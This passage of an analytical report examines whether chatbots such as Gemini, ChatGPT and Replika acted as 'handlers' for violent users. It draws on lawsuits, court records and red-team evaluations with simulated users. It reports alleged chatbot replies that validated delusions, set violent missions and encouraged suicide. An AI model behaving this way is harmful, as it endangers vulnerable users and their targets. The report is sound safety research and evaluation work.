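The Wall Street Journal reviewed some of the transcripts, and its report, carried by To Vima, separates what they show from what the lawsuit alleges. In the transcripts, Gemini wrote sympathetically to Gavalas about his wife and later wrote to him about his coming death. It reminded him several times that it was a language model in a role-play, but the story then resumed. At times it tried to end the conversation. The Journal relies mainly on the lawsuit for the missions, but adds that Gavalas told Gemini he had gone to the site armed. What Gemini wrote about suicide therefore has better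 independent support than what it wrote about the truck.

Google wrote in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A Google spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. According to Peter Beck of Court Watch, Google also told the court that Gemini once tried to end a conversation out of concern for Gavalas, who replied that it had misunderstood him. Google does not deny in any of these statements that Gemini wrote the messages.

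Google's legal arguments don't depend on the details of the log, so a court could accept either one without deciding what happened. In a May motion to dismiss the case, the company argued that a chatbot's changing output can't be the subject of a product liability claim (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In July, it also argued that nobody can base such a claim on words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026).

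The two sides' accounts of the role-play can both be true. The father alleges that in August Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, and that Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". The transcripts show Gemini telling him at other times that they were. If both accounts are true, the dates matter a good deal, because a reminder in early September would have done little to help Gavalas by the end of the month, when he was sitting outside a cargo depot.

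The complaint's account of the safeguards is also puzzling. It states that "no self-harm detection was triggered" (Fortune, 2026), but according to Chow it also counts 38 "sensitive query" flags on his messages inside Google. The quoted statement may mean that the flags led to nothing. The hotline referrals suggest that some safeguard was working, at least within the conversation.

### Coding the missions

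The airport mission belongs in the column for allegations. If the quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, it would receive marks for target selection, logistics and escalation, and in all three the chatbot's replies were specific and directed the user. No other case so far has an entry for replies that were both specific and directing. The instructions resemble Hussain's orders to Abdulkader, which also named a target and an address and set out a sequence. Beck also quotes Gemini as calling the operation off: "The mission is compromised. I am calling an abort."

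The main difference is that almost all of Gemini's information was false. There was no robot, and the door code didn't open the door. The coding sheet records how closely a reply fits the user's plan, so it gives false information the same level as true information. Gemini's instructions gave less practical help than Hussain's manual. But the addresses were real, and Jay Edelson, the father's lawyer, argues that finding actual buildings there strengthened Gavalas's belief. If an ordinary truck had arrived at the right time, its driver might have been in danger.

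After the mission failed, which should have made the story less believable, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that the Department of Homeland Security had him under surveillance. This explained the missing truck and made the conspiracy look larger. Kassim gave Hervouët a new task when she no longer wanted the first. Gavalas, by contrast, was still willing, and the alleged message kept him available for the next mission. The published quotations don't show whether he had expressed any doubt, so it is unclear whether the message counts as reassurance.

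When Gavalas wrote that he was terrified of dying, Gemini allegedly answered that he was choosing "to arrive". Such a reply is clearly encouragement, but by then Gavalas was the only person in danger, so the coder records it under the separate code for encouraging suicide and leaves the code for a handler's reassurance blank. Merging the two codes would make the attack plot look better documented than it is.

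### Private victims

Three other cases have similar features but only partly fit the comparison with terrorist handlers. The actual or intended victims were private individuals, most of whom the user knew or had fixated on, and the motive was a delusion or personal grievance rather than an ideology.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He believed that she was spying on him and had tried to poison him. According to the Online Journalism Awards, reporters found dozens of hours of posts about his conversations with "Bobby", a character that ChatGPT played. This record is unusual because Soelberg, not a lawyer, chose what to publish. He thought he had uncovered a plot, so he was likely to post the replies that agreed with him.

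Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT allegedly affirmed that the poisoning was a "betrayal". Under the coding rules, this reply gets no mark, because agreeing that somebody has treated the user badly isn't escalation. That rule makes sense when a manager really did humiliate the user, but it works badly here, because there had been no poisoning and each agreement reinforced the false belief. A coder should record such a reply in the "other" column as support for a false belief about an identifiable person. It counts as escalation only if the chatbot turns that belief towards violence.

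The Pittsburgh case has a firmer outcome but provides little evidence of what the chatbot did. In March 2026, a man pleaded guilty to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. Court documents describe how he relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. This shows how he used the conversations, but he could have found justification in replies that offered none. Without ChatGPT's replies, we can identify escalation only as a possibility and cannot assess the other functions.

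The strongest allegation comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. If this is true, ChatGPT supported the belief that gave her a motive and also provided specific logistical help. It would matter a great deal whether she asked for the plan or ChatGPT offered one.

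A handler also has less to do in these cases. Hussain had to find a soldier for Abdulkader to target, because Abdulkader had a cause but no particular enemy, while nobody had to choose Soelberg's mother for him. When someone has a delusion about a person close to them, a chatbot that confirms who is to blame can have much the same effect as target selection had for Islamic State's recruits, even if it never mentions an attack. That is a reason to study the Connecticut logs closely, but not to count a family killing as a terrorist plot.

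### How role-play and delusion produce reassurance

A human handler calmed a recruit's nerves because he wanted the attack, but a chatbot can give the same reassurance merely by continuing a conversation. When a user supplies a premise, such as that he is an assassin or that spies are following him, the chatbot's replies treat it as true unless its training prevents this. If the user later has a doubt, the chatbot can draw on the story to answer it. Gavalas sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate, and it allegedly replied that it had run the plate and that the car belonged to the agents from Miami.

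Affection adds to this. When Chail asked whether Sarai still loved him now that it knew what he was, a cold answer would have broken the relationship that the app exists to provide. But from a warm answer, someone planning to kill learns that he can keep his plan without losing the affection of the one listener he cares about. Chail wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. A friend who knew as much as Sarai did could have argued with him or told someone.

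The chatbot's character can become the cause for which the user acts. Chail expected to join Sarai, and Gavalas allegedly set out to rescue Gemini. Allen describes the death of Alex Taylor, a man with a long history of mental illness who believed that OpenAI had murdered Juliet, his ChatGPT companion. Police shot him dead in June 2025 after he wielded a knife. Unlike Islamic State's handlers, these characters did not need an organisation to give them authority.

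Chail's case suggests that a chatbot's reminders that it is an AI can fail, which bears on Google's defence that Gemini said it was one. On 18 December he challenged Sarai about its programming, and it answered, "I'm a robot through and through." The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard concluded that Chail sometimes tested reality but did not accept the results. When a chatbot gives a disclaimer and then continues the same story, the user may learn only that disclaimers are temporary. Researchers can use simulated users to test how often that happens.

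None of this shows that role-play is normally dangerous. Allen compares it to violent video games, which don't make the average player more violent, and thinks the risk lies with a few people who are already very unwell. Role-play can also discourage violence. Within the fantasy, Sarai told Chail that his purpose was to live, and by his account this reached him when he was standing in the castle grounds.

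### Who led

The steps in the Windsor and Miami cases look quite different from those at Florida State, the best documented of the information cases.

| Step | Windsor | Miami, as alleged | Florida State, from excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent aim | Chail | Gemini | The accused |
| Target | Chail; Sarai's part in the location is unclear | Gemini | The accused |
| Timing | Chail, who asked Sarai to approve a change | Gemini | The accused |
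| Weapon | Chail | Gemini for guns; unclear for the knives | The accused |

Sarai took the initiative once in a way the table doesn't show. On 9 December, it asked Chail how he felt about role-play and suggested a romantic one. The table excludes this because it wasn't a step towards an attack, but the romance later gave Chail a reason to die.

Chail's case is more like Florida State than Miami, although the tone of his chatbot's replies was nothing like ChatGPT's on the final morning at Florida State. A chatbot can encourage a user a great deal while proposing almost nothing. So far, the only examples of high initiative come from lawsuits. Besides the Gemini case, Allen mentions a Texas suit from December 2024, in which a character on Character.ai allegedly suggested to a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. If that is accurate, the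 user brought an ordinary complaint and the chatbot was the first to mention violence.

The type of proceeding may explain part of this pattern. Sentencing records focus on the defendant's choices because the judge has to consider what the defendant decided, while a plaintiff quotes the chatbot's orders to show what the product did. In the Gavalas case, the messages just before the first mission would be better evidence of who took the initiative than the orders themselves, because they would show whether he was already writing about captives and secret agents when Gemini told him where to drive.

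## Testing chatbots with simulated users

In these tests, a simulated user's messages come from a script, a researcher typing in character or another language model. Because the researcher controls the user's side of the conversation, nobody has to guess who first mentioned a target or a date. The researcher can also repeat the same conversation twenty times or hold it with ten different chatbots.

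A test with simulated users can at least show how a chatbot usually replies to a given kind of user. Attack records can't show this, because there are only about a dozen of them and they leave out the angry users who never attacked anyone.

### Designing a test

A test begins with a profile of the simulated user's situation, grievance, purpose and way of writing. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) based six profiles on clinical research. Their test concerns suicide rather than attacks on others, but much of the design would carry over. They also tested three characters on Character.ai (a best friend, a therapist and a bully) to separate the character's effect from the underlying model's.

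The conversation then needs stages. In a test for the handler's functions, the user might complain about someone, say that he wants to hurt them, ask for practical help and finally lose his nerve. The last stage is easy to leave out, but without it the test can't show how the chatbot responds to doubt. Liao and colleagues settled on 20 turns after finding in pilot runs that most conversations stopped changing much after about 15. Even 20 turns is short compared with the three weeks that Chail talked to Sarai.

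Researchers also have to decide what the simulated user writes after the chatbot refuses. A fixed script sends every chatbot the same messages, but they soon stop making sense because they don't respond to what the chatbot wrote. A researcher who improvises sounds more natural but may push harder wherever a chatbot seems weak. A language model can play the user in hundreds of conversations, but it may give up or persist where a person wouldn't. Liao and colleagues used this method to collect 960 conversations.

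Chatbots' replies are partly random, so each conversation needs several runs. Even twenty runs without an encouraging reply don't rule out a problem. If one conversation in seven went wrong on average, the chance of seeing none in twenty would still be (6/7)^20, or about 5 percent. Counting conversations is safer than counting replies, because replies in the same conversation depend on one another.

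A control user asks the same practical questions for an innocent reason. If a chatbot helps 4 of 20 users who have hinted at violence and 19 of 20 who are planning a charity event, it seems to be responding to the hints. If it helps only 5 of the 20 event planners, it is probably refusing the subject whatever the user's reason, and its low score with the first group is much weaker evidence that it responds to hints of violence.

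As in transcript coding, each reply should get separate scores for information, encouragement and discouragement. With a single net score, a chatbot that encouraged the user twice and then discouraged him twice would get the same zero as one that did neither.

### Practical help

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested mainly whether chatbots would give practical help. It worked with CNN in November and December 2025 on the tests for its report, *Killer Apps*. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios involved school shootings, assassinations, knife attacks and bombings. Gizmodo reports that the researchers used accounts in the United States and the European Union, tried each scenario twice in each location on every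 chatbot, and collected 720 replies. Their messages included clues to the user's outlook, such as racist or antisemitic remarks.

ASIS International reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their replies. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Desmarais (2026) describes the result much as the article's headline does, *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks*, but a chatbot could be one of the eight and still refuse nearly half the time.

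The CCDH counted a reply as help if the user could act on it, whether or not the chatbot told him anything new. Perplexity is built around web search, so its perfect score may partly reflect how easily anyone could find the same pages. Running the questions through an ordinary search engine would show how much the chatbots added. However, the user had given the chatbot clues to his state of mind, and in that context the coding rules can classify an ordinary fact as help with target selection or logistics.

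Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as a "wrapper" for ChatGPT, meaning that it runs on OpenAI's model, yet in the tests My AI mostly refused and ChatGPT mostly helped. If the two were using similar models at the time, Snapchat's own instructions and filters probably made much of the difference. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which audited four chatbots against the harms listed in a Canadian bill, distinguishes a model from the systems that a provider builds on it. The public app may behave differently from the version that other companies connect to, which has fewer added instructions and filters, so testers should record which one they tested.

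### Encouragement

Encouragement seems to be much rarer than practical help. In the CCDH's test, Engadget reports, Character.ai encouraged violence seven times.

Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan tested ten chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, and published the results in July 2026 as *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. Two analysts talked to each chatbot about hatred of Jews, women and migrants. On each subject they played a curious newcomer, a convinced believer and a believer who wanted to act. Conversations ran for up to ten turns, because longer conversations give encouragement more time to develop. The analysts' first two messages were fixed, and they improvised the rest from a guide. The 180 conversations produced about 1,800 replies. Both analysts coded every reply and rated its risk from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

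Arya did far worse than the other chatbots, with 162 of its 180 replies rated 4 or higher. It belongs to Gab, a platform with a large far-right following, and Dukić and colleagues mostly analyse it separately, as a system designed to reinforce a particular worldview. The other nine chatbots produced 54 such replies in total, or one in 30 of their replies. The companion app Nomi accounted for 22 of them and Gemini 3 for 14, while ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none.

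Dukić and colleagues labelled 29 replies, 26 of them Arya's, as encouraging users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups, which would be escalation in the handler scheme. When the user wanted to act, the mainstream chatbots were vague or uncritical about violence nine times. So the researchers' statement that no chatbot suggested or encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued for staying within the law, is true only in a narrow sense.

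For the nine mainstream chatbots, the average risk rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, and in some conversations Nomi rejected an extremist idea at first but adopted it by the end. Claude's didn't rise. After a chatbot challenged the user, its next reply accepted his framing without question about a quarter of the time.

The analysts may have caused part of the rise. They were free to press harder when they noticed a weakness, so a chatbot that showed one early probably faced tougher messages later. They had also set up the companion characters to be "edgy", "loyal" and "judgement-free", which may explain some of the gap between companions and general-purpose chatbots. Neither problem explains what may be the most worrying result, that the chatbots became hardly any more careful as the danger became more obvious. The average risk was 1.8 with the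 newcomer, 1.6 with the believer and 1.7 with the believer who wanted to act.

*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes a September 2025 test in which a researcher simulated seven users of Ourdream AI, a companion app. They were an Islamist, a far-right user, an incel (a man who blames women for his lack of a sexual relationship), an accelerationist (someone who wants to hasten society's collapse), a communist, an anarchist and a man who thought violence justified. All followed a fixed script with five stages, from a complaint to an open commitment to violence, with a companion set to be submissive, neutral or dominant.

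The researcher ran each combination three times, producing 63 conversations of up to ten messages each. A reply that affirmed or acknowledged the user's message without challenging it added half a point, and a discouraging reply subtracted half a point. The researcher ended a conversation if its total score fell below −1. About 28 percent of conversations scored at least 4 out of a possible 5.

The script moved the user to the next stage whatever the companion wrote, unless the stop rule ended the conversation. The article therefore overstates the companion's role when it describes these as conversations in which the app "progressed users to the explicit violence tier" without active discouragement. The 28 percent is better read as how often the companion went along with a user who was already leading the conversation toward violence.

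Results varied widely by ideology. With a dominant companion, the accelerationist averaged the full 5 points, while the incel and the far-right user averaged −1. The article attributes the difference to bias in the training data, but three runs per combination on one app are too few to settle this. Dukić and colleagues found almost no difference in average risk between their three kinds of hatred, and the mainstream chatbots they tested gave slightly more high-risk replies about women than about Jews or migrants.

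The article's totals are also not quite consistent. It reports that the stop rule ended 45 percent of conversations, and those conversations should all have finished with a negative score. But it lists only 31 percent as de-escalating early, and the other 69 percent all scored 1 or more. The researcher may have stopped some conversations for other reasons, such as a refusal to continue.

### Discouragement

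A chatbot can withhold help without trying to change the user's mind. In the CCDH's test, only Claude consistently discouraged the user from an attack, doing so in 76 percent of its replies. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, puts Claude's refusals at 68 percent and its assistance at 31 percent. If all three figures refer to the same replies, even Claude, the chatbot with the best record, must have both helped and discouraged the user in at least 7 percent of them.

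*DelusionEval*, from August 2026, scores the two behaviours separately and uses real people's messages instead of simulated ones. Its 589 conversation excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, come from 18 of the users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied. The model being tested receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A second model grades that reply. The reply is then discarded, and the test continues from the original transcript. The method therefore measures how a model behaves when it enters a conversation that has already gone wrong, but it can't show whether the model would have let the conversation go wrong.

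The table shows the percentage of replies in which selected models helped with or encouraged violence, and the percentage in which they discouraged it. The two columns come from different conversations, and each is based on only four people.

| Model | Helped with or encouraged violence | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7 | 51.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 14.9 |
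| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Original chatbot | 14.6 | 19.1 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely supported violence or objected to it. Grok 4.20 supported violence more often than any other model, but it also discouraged violence more than any model outside the GPT-5.4 family. A single safety score would have obscured both patterns. A chatbot needn't object in every reply, so GPT-5.4's 51 percent doesn't mean that it failed half the time.

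Every model in the test discouraged self-harm more often than violence. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, discouraged self-harm in 47.4 percent of replies and violence in 16 percent. The self-harm and violence conversations differed, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern holds for models from five developers. Perhaps companies have put more work into preventing suicide, which has been the subject of many of the lawsuits against them.

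GPT-5.4 also discouraged violence less often when given more of the earlier conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm 30 percent of the time, which rose to 41.1 percent after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. The Florida State log is far longer than 350 messages, though ChatGPT would not have processed all of it at once.

How a chatbot objects also matters. In 12 percent of the cases where the Ourdream companion de-escalated, it did so by insulting the user and treating his beliefs as weakness. The script counts this as success, but a man who already feels despised might take the insult as confirmation. Changing the subject is gentler but not much more useful. For example, when an analyst playing an antisemite made a hostile remark about Jews, Replika responded by thanking the analyst for a pair of jeans.

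### Whether newer models do better

In *DelusionEval*, OpenAI's GPT-4o supported violence in 9.3 percent of replies, while the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 0.7 percent, or about two replies out of 280. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the newer version of Google's smaller Flash-Lite model supported violence in 11.4 percent of replies, up from 8.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 supported violence more often than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the results come from so few people that this difference may be due to chance.

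Between May and July 2026, Liao and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, but only on suicide. They counted harmful behaviours, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 per conversation and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4, compared with 12 for Grok 4.3 and about 15 for the companion apps. Still, nearly half of the conversations with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one. The older models handled self-harm better than violence, so good results on suicide don't show that a model would handle attacks well.

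A model's rank also depends heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average risk of the ten chatbots that Dukić and colleagues tested, and Grok 4 had the second lowest. In *DelusionEval*, the same Claude model discouraged violence in only about one reply in seven, and a later Grok model scored worst for supporting violence. The most likely explanation is that the conversations started differently. Dukić and colleagues began a new conversation with a recognisable extremist, whereas *DelusionEval* placed each model in an intimate conversation in which another chatbot had been agreeing with the user for some time. Chail's later conversations with Sarai were more like those in *DelusionEval*.

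Providers have released newer models since these tests. Results differ so much between versions, and even between two sizes of the same version, that a provider would need to repeat the test for each release, on both the model and the app.

### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users tend to be more open about their intentions than real ones. The simulated believer who wants to act says so, and the CCDH's simulated users dropped plain hints. In the published excerpts, the accused in the Florida State case never told ChatGPT that he meant to attack anyone. A chatbot might therefore recognise the danger more often in a test than in real use. Models may also notice that they are being tested. *DelusionEval* warns that its replacement names, which sometimes came with professional titles, could have looked odd enough to reveal the test.

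Neither Dukić and colleagues nor the Ourdream researcher included a control user. This matters most for Ourdream, because a companion designed to agree with people might respond just as warmly to a complaint about a neighbour's parking. Without a control, it is hard to tell how much of the 28 percent is related to extremism.

Using a model as grader makes large tests affordable but adds errors. *DelusionEval* took its grading instructions from Moore and colleagues, whose label for supporting violence had produced many false alarms. It used GPT-5.1 as its grader, and Liao and colleagues used GPT-5.4. In both studies, then, an OpenAI model graded other OpenAI models, which did well. Nothing suggests that the graders were biased, but regrading a sample with another company's model would be a cheap check.

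Some of the testers want particular laws. Imran Ahmed, who heads the CCDH, campaigns on its findings and told a conference in April 2026 that "AI whispers to one", according to Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026). Dukić and colleagues end with recommendations to the British government, whose AI Security Institute funded their work. Some money also comes from the companies under test, since OpenAI and Google both supported *DelusionEval*. These interests are a reason to look for full transcripts and scoring rules, and to give more weight to results that testers with different interests share. The closest example is the low scores of companion apps, which a campaigning institute and a Singaporean government agency both found.

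No test measured whether a real person would act. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* calls the companion "both handler and confidant", but says that the simulation shows only how the companion behaves and that any effect on a user is inferred from psychology. The scripted user in the Ourdream test sent the same next message after a warm reply as after a cold one, so the test couldn't show whether warmth made any difference.

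## Judging whether the chatbot acted as a handler

Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot tends to reply, but not whether a reply changed what a real attacker did. Someone has to judge that case by case, and people who read the same messages often disagree. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "handler" means and whether a program with no desire for an attack can be one.

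### Function and intention

The functional view defines a handler by what the attacker receives, so whoever performs the four functions is a handler. Islamic State's handlers performed them mostly by message, and a chatbot can write the same messages. On this view, a chatbot was a handler if its replies served those functions for a user who had revealed a violent purpose, regardless of how the replies were generated.

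A coder can apply this view to a log without guessing at anyone's state of mind, but it covers too many cases. The undercover FBI agent who urged Elton Simpson to "tear up Texas" performed the escalation function, yet few people would call the agent his handler. A reckless friend might perform two or three of the functions in one evening. Requiring a minimum number of functions wouldn't help much, because one reassuring message at a critical moment could influence an attacker more than a month of practical advice.

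On the intentional view, a handler must want the attack to happen and have some control over the person who will carry it out. A chatbot has neither the aim nor the control, so it can't be a handler. The view also sensibly implies that the FBI agent wasn't a handler either, since the agent presumably wanted an arrest rather than an attack.

The argument from control is weak because human handlers had so little of it. Usaamah Rahim dropped the victim Junaid Hussain had chosen for him, Sarah Hervouët backed out of Rachid Kassim's first plan, and Justin Sullivan wouldn't even make a video. If control were necessary, Hussain would not count as Rahim's handler. A defender of the intentional view could require only some means of pressure, such as Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani's promise to vouch for Emanuel Lutchman in Libya, but an affectionate chatbot can exert pressure too. If the complaint against Google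 is accurate, Jonathan Gavalas drove armed to the place Gemini named and two days later went where it sent him next, which is more obedience than Hussain ever got from Rahim.

The argument from aim is stronger. Hussain wanted attacks before he met any particular recruit, and when one failed him he could look for another. Nothing in the Windsor record suggests that Sarai wanted the Queen dead. It approved of Jaswant Singh Chail's plan, but it also told him that his purpose was to live, which would have been a foolish thing for a handler to say if he needed Chail to attack. It is debatable whether language models have aims of any kind, but nobody has produced evidence that one aimed at an attack in these cases.

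Police can arrest a human handler who wants attacks, and the deaths of a few such handlers probably helped reduce the number of remotely guided plots after 2016. When a chatbot encourages violence by accident, there is nobody behind it to arrest, so the provider has to change the product.

### Tool and environment

In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, Brown (2026) argues that the chatbot was only an instrument. According to Brown, the accused asked questions that plenty of people ask for innocent reasons, and ChatGPT gave neutral answers that he could have found through a basic internet search. Brown concludes that refusing to discuss such subjects would make the product worse for researchers, hunters and frightened students without stopping a determined criminal. OpenAI's public defence also relies on the claims that the answers were factual and the information was public.

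Brown also points out that the questions may have come in separate sessions, and that nobody had shown ChatGPT could recall the earlier ones. This argument is good for the months before the shooting but weaker for the final day, when the accused asked within hours about news coverage, a number of victims, the student union's busy times and guns. Brown adds that people blamed social media, video games and violent television in turn. That is a reason for caution, but unlike television, a chatbot answers the individual user.

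The instrument view is also of little use for judging replies that contain no information, such as the chatbot telling Chail that his plan was wise, which a search engine could not have done.

Varga's environment view begins there. Varga accepts that people use chatbots as tools, but argues that long, agreeable conversation can also shape a person's intentions when neither the user nor the developer is steering towards violence. His framework has five mechanisms:

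- Sycophantic validation: the chatbot supports a grievance that friends or relatives would have questioned.
- Parasocial bonding: the user grows attached to the chatbot and comes to trust it.
- Incremental normalisation: an extreme remark that goes unchallenged becomes the starting point for the next session.
- Invisibility: nobody outside the conversation can see what is happening and step in.
- Perceived autonomy of beliefs: the chatbot returns the user's ideas in the user's own language, so the user feels no outside influence.

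Varga calls the result a "synthetic handler", a trusted figure that emerges, without anyone having to program it, from the model's training and people's readiness to bond with anything that converses well. He says explicitly that the model has no intent, so his handler would fail the intentional test.

Varga is also fairly open about the limits of the framework, some of which extends older ideas about radicalisation to a new setting. An earlier version, HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, was bolder. It compared the chatbot to a room "that changes how they think", while the July 2026 version describes a room with the capacity to influence how they think. The earlier version also found elements of both tool and environment in the Finnish school stabbing, but the July version finds only sustained use as a tool. These revisions run against Varga's commercial interest, since he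 has a monitoring product of his own, and they make the July version more believable.

Not all of the mechanisms describe a handler. Invisibility doesn't influence anyone, and encryption gave human handlers the same protection. Perceived autonomy is close to the opposite of handling, since Hussain's recruits knew that somebody was instructing them. Chail and Gavalas apparently believed this about themselves too, because each treated the chatbot as a separate being with wishes of its own.

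The best evidence for Varga's view would be someone who formed a violent aim only after months of conversation with a chatbot. Chail, his example of bonding, already had his aim and his crossbow when he met Sarai. Varga considers Tumbler Ridge the clearest case. Plaintiffs there allege that ChatGPT used its memory feature to build a detailed profile of the attacker over several months, tracking her grievances and expressing empathy. But her troubles went back years, so the logs would have to show that her intentions changed after ChatGPT's replies, not just that the replies adapted to her. The Gavalas case, which Varga doesn't discuss, would fit his argument better if the complaint is accurate, because the violent missions allegedly originated with Gemini.

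### Handler and chatbot side by side

| | Human handler | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Wanted an attack | No evidence that it wanted one |
| Initiative | Varied: al-Sudani picked Lutchman's date, but Junead Khan seems to have settled on his own type of target | Low at Windsor and in the Florida State excerpts; high in the complaint against Google |
| Control | Weak; recruits changed targets or backed out | Usually weak; Gavalas allegedly followed orders |
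| Availability | Often in constant contact, but could be busy, arrested or killed | Any hour, unless the provider closes the account |
| Memory | Remembered a recruit, but knew only what the recruit revealed | Depends on the product; some carry details between sessions |
| Money | Sometimes; al-Sudani arranged $700 for Mohamed Jalloh | None reported |
| Contacts | Could introduce plotters to one another | No introductions to accomplices reported |
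| Claiming the attack | Collected pledges and videos for Islamic State | No organisation to make a claim |

A chatbot has no organisation behind it to supply money, contacts or a public claim of responsibility, but this may not make it a much poorer handler. Al-Sudani's money and introduction did little for Jalloh's plot, and availability may matter more to someone whose nerve fails in the middle of the night.

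It makes most sense to describe which of a handler's functions a chatbot performed, and to reserve the word "handler" for people who intended to act as one. Readers can check a statement like "The chatbot gave reassurance and specific logistical help" against the log. Calling the chatbot "his handler" suggests an intention that nobody has found and leaves out which functions it performed.

### What would have happened otherwise

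To judge how much the chatbot mattered, an investigator can ask whether the attack would have happened without it and, if so, whether it would have had the same target and done the same harm. The investigator needs to answer each question twice, once supposing the attacker had no chatbot and once supposing the attacker had a search engine instead. An attacker with a search engine could still find public information, so comparing the two answers helps to separate the effect of information from the effect of conversation.

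The investigator starts with evidence outside the chat log. Purchases, job applications, searches and remarks to friends can show when the user formed his intention and made his preparations. The investigator then lists the replies that did what a handler would do, notes what the user did after each one, and looks for other places where he could have got the same help. The conclusions should be no more precise than "probably", "probably not" or "unknown", and they must allow for the possibility that the chatbot may have prevented harm.

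Among the cases in which a chatbot supplied information, the Florida State shooting is the best one for testing whether it acted as a handler. No jury has yet found that the accused was the gunman, but this analysis assumes he was. In every published exchange, he raised the subject himself, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT gave him the idea. He would probably have carried out an attack without it. The unpublished conversations about ideology could change that conclusion.

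He would probably also have chosen the same target. He was a student there and could have learned when the student union was busy by walking past it.

The harm is much harder to judge. About three minutes before the shooting began, ChatGPT told him how to operate a shotgun. The answer may have mattered a great deal, unless he already knew how or relied on a different weapon, in which case it changed nothing. A search engine would probably have led him to the same facts, but perhaps not in three minutes. The chats alone can't show whether the answer mattered, though forensic evidence about the weapons could partly settle it.

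ChatGPT assured him that a shooting with the number of victims he named would almost certainly get national coverage. Of its answers, this one would have been the hardest to get from a search engine, which would have returned articles about other shootings and left him to draw the conclusion. It is unknown whether being told directly mattered to him. Even his own testimony might not settle the question, since a defendant has an obvious reason to blame the chatbot.

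In the Windsor case, the evidence from outside the chat log is much better. It shows that Chail had his plan and his crossbow before he joined Replika, so he would probably have attempted some kind of attack anyway. Still, he kept asking Sarai for approval, so he may have been open to being told no.

Without Sarai, the intended victim would have been the same, but the place and date are less certain. Three days before the attack, Chail asked whether he could go earlier than planned, and Sarai approved. Nobody was injured. By Chail's account, he came out of hiding partly because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live. Without that remark, he might have stayed hidden for longer with a loaded crossbow, so Sarai's absence could have made the outcome worse as well as better.

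A search engine is a poor comparison for the chatbot in Chail's case, because he wanted to know whether he was still loved. A friend would be a fairer comparison, but he wrote that he was lying to nearly everyone else, so without the chatbot he might have confided in no one.

A more useful comparison for a provider is with a chatbot that behaved better. Such a chatbot might have asked the accused in Florida why he wanted to know, or told Chail on 5 December that killing people was wrong. Some users would have stopped to think, and others would have opened a different app. No record of an attack can show which a particular man would have done.

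Data on many users would help, but would give only a probability that a chatbot caused any particular user's attack. Nobody has such figures for real users, but suppose that 4 in 10,000 angry and isolated chatbot users attack someone, compared with 3 in 10,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. If chatbots never prevented an attack, they would account for one in four of the attacks by users, though the figures wouldn't identify which one. If chatbots also prevented some attacks, they must have caused more than one in four to leave the same total.

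### What threat assessors have seen

Threat assessment practitioners have access to confidential cases that researchers don't. Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that practitioners are seeing "facilitated fixation". A vulnerable person who is already dwelling on something unhealthy wants validation, and the chatbot provides it, along with research on weapons or surveillance. Within minutes, the person can have a plan that, in Ringrose's view, they could never have put together alone.

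This account falls between Brown's and Varga's. The fixation comes first, as it would if the chatbot were only a tool, but the conversation then strengthens it. Ringrose also contradicts Brown about the search engine. Both could be right about different people, because a list of public web pages is enough for someone organised but much less useful to someone who isn't. A test could compare how far people get on a harmless planning task with a chatbot and with a search engine.

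One of the other practitioners warned that individual cases don't prove that the technology alone can cause violence, since attackers usually have several motives and influences. Several practitioners still thought that chatbots were uniquely able to speed up violent thinking and planning. The article relies on five practitioners, most of them anonymous. The one who described half a dozen recent cases said that most of them involved a risk of workplace violence. Practitioners see only people who have already worried somebody, so they would never meet a chatbot user who complained for a month and then felt better.

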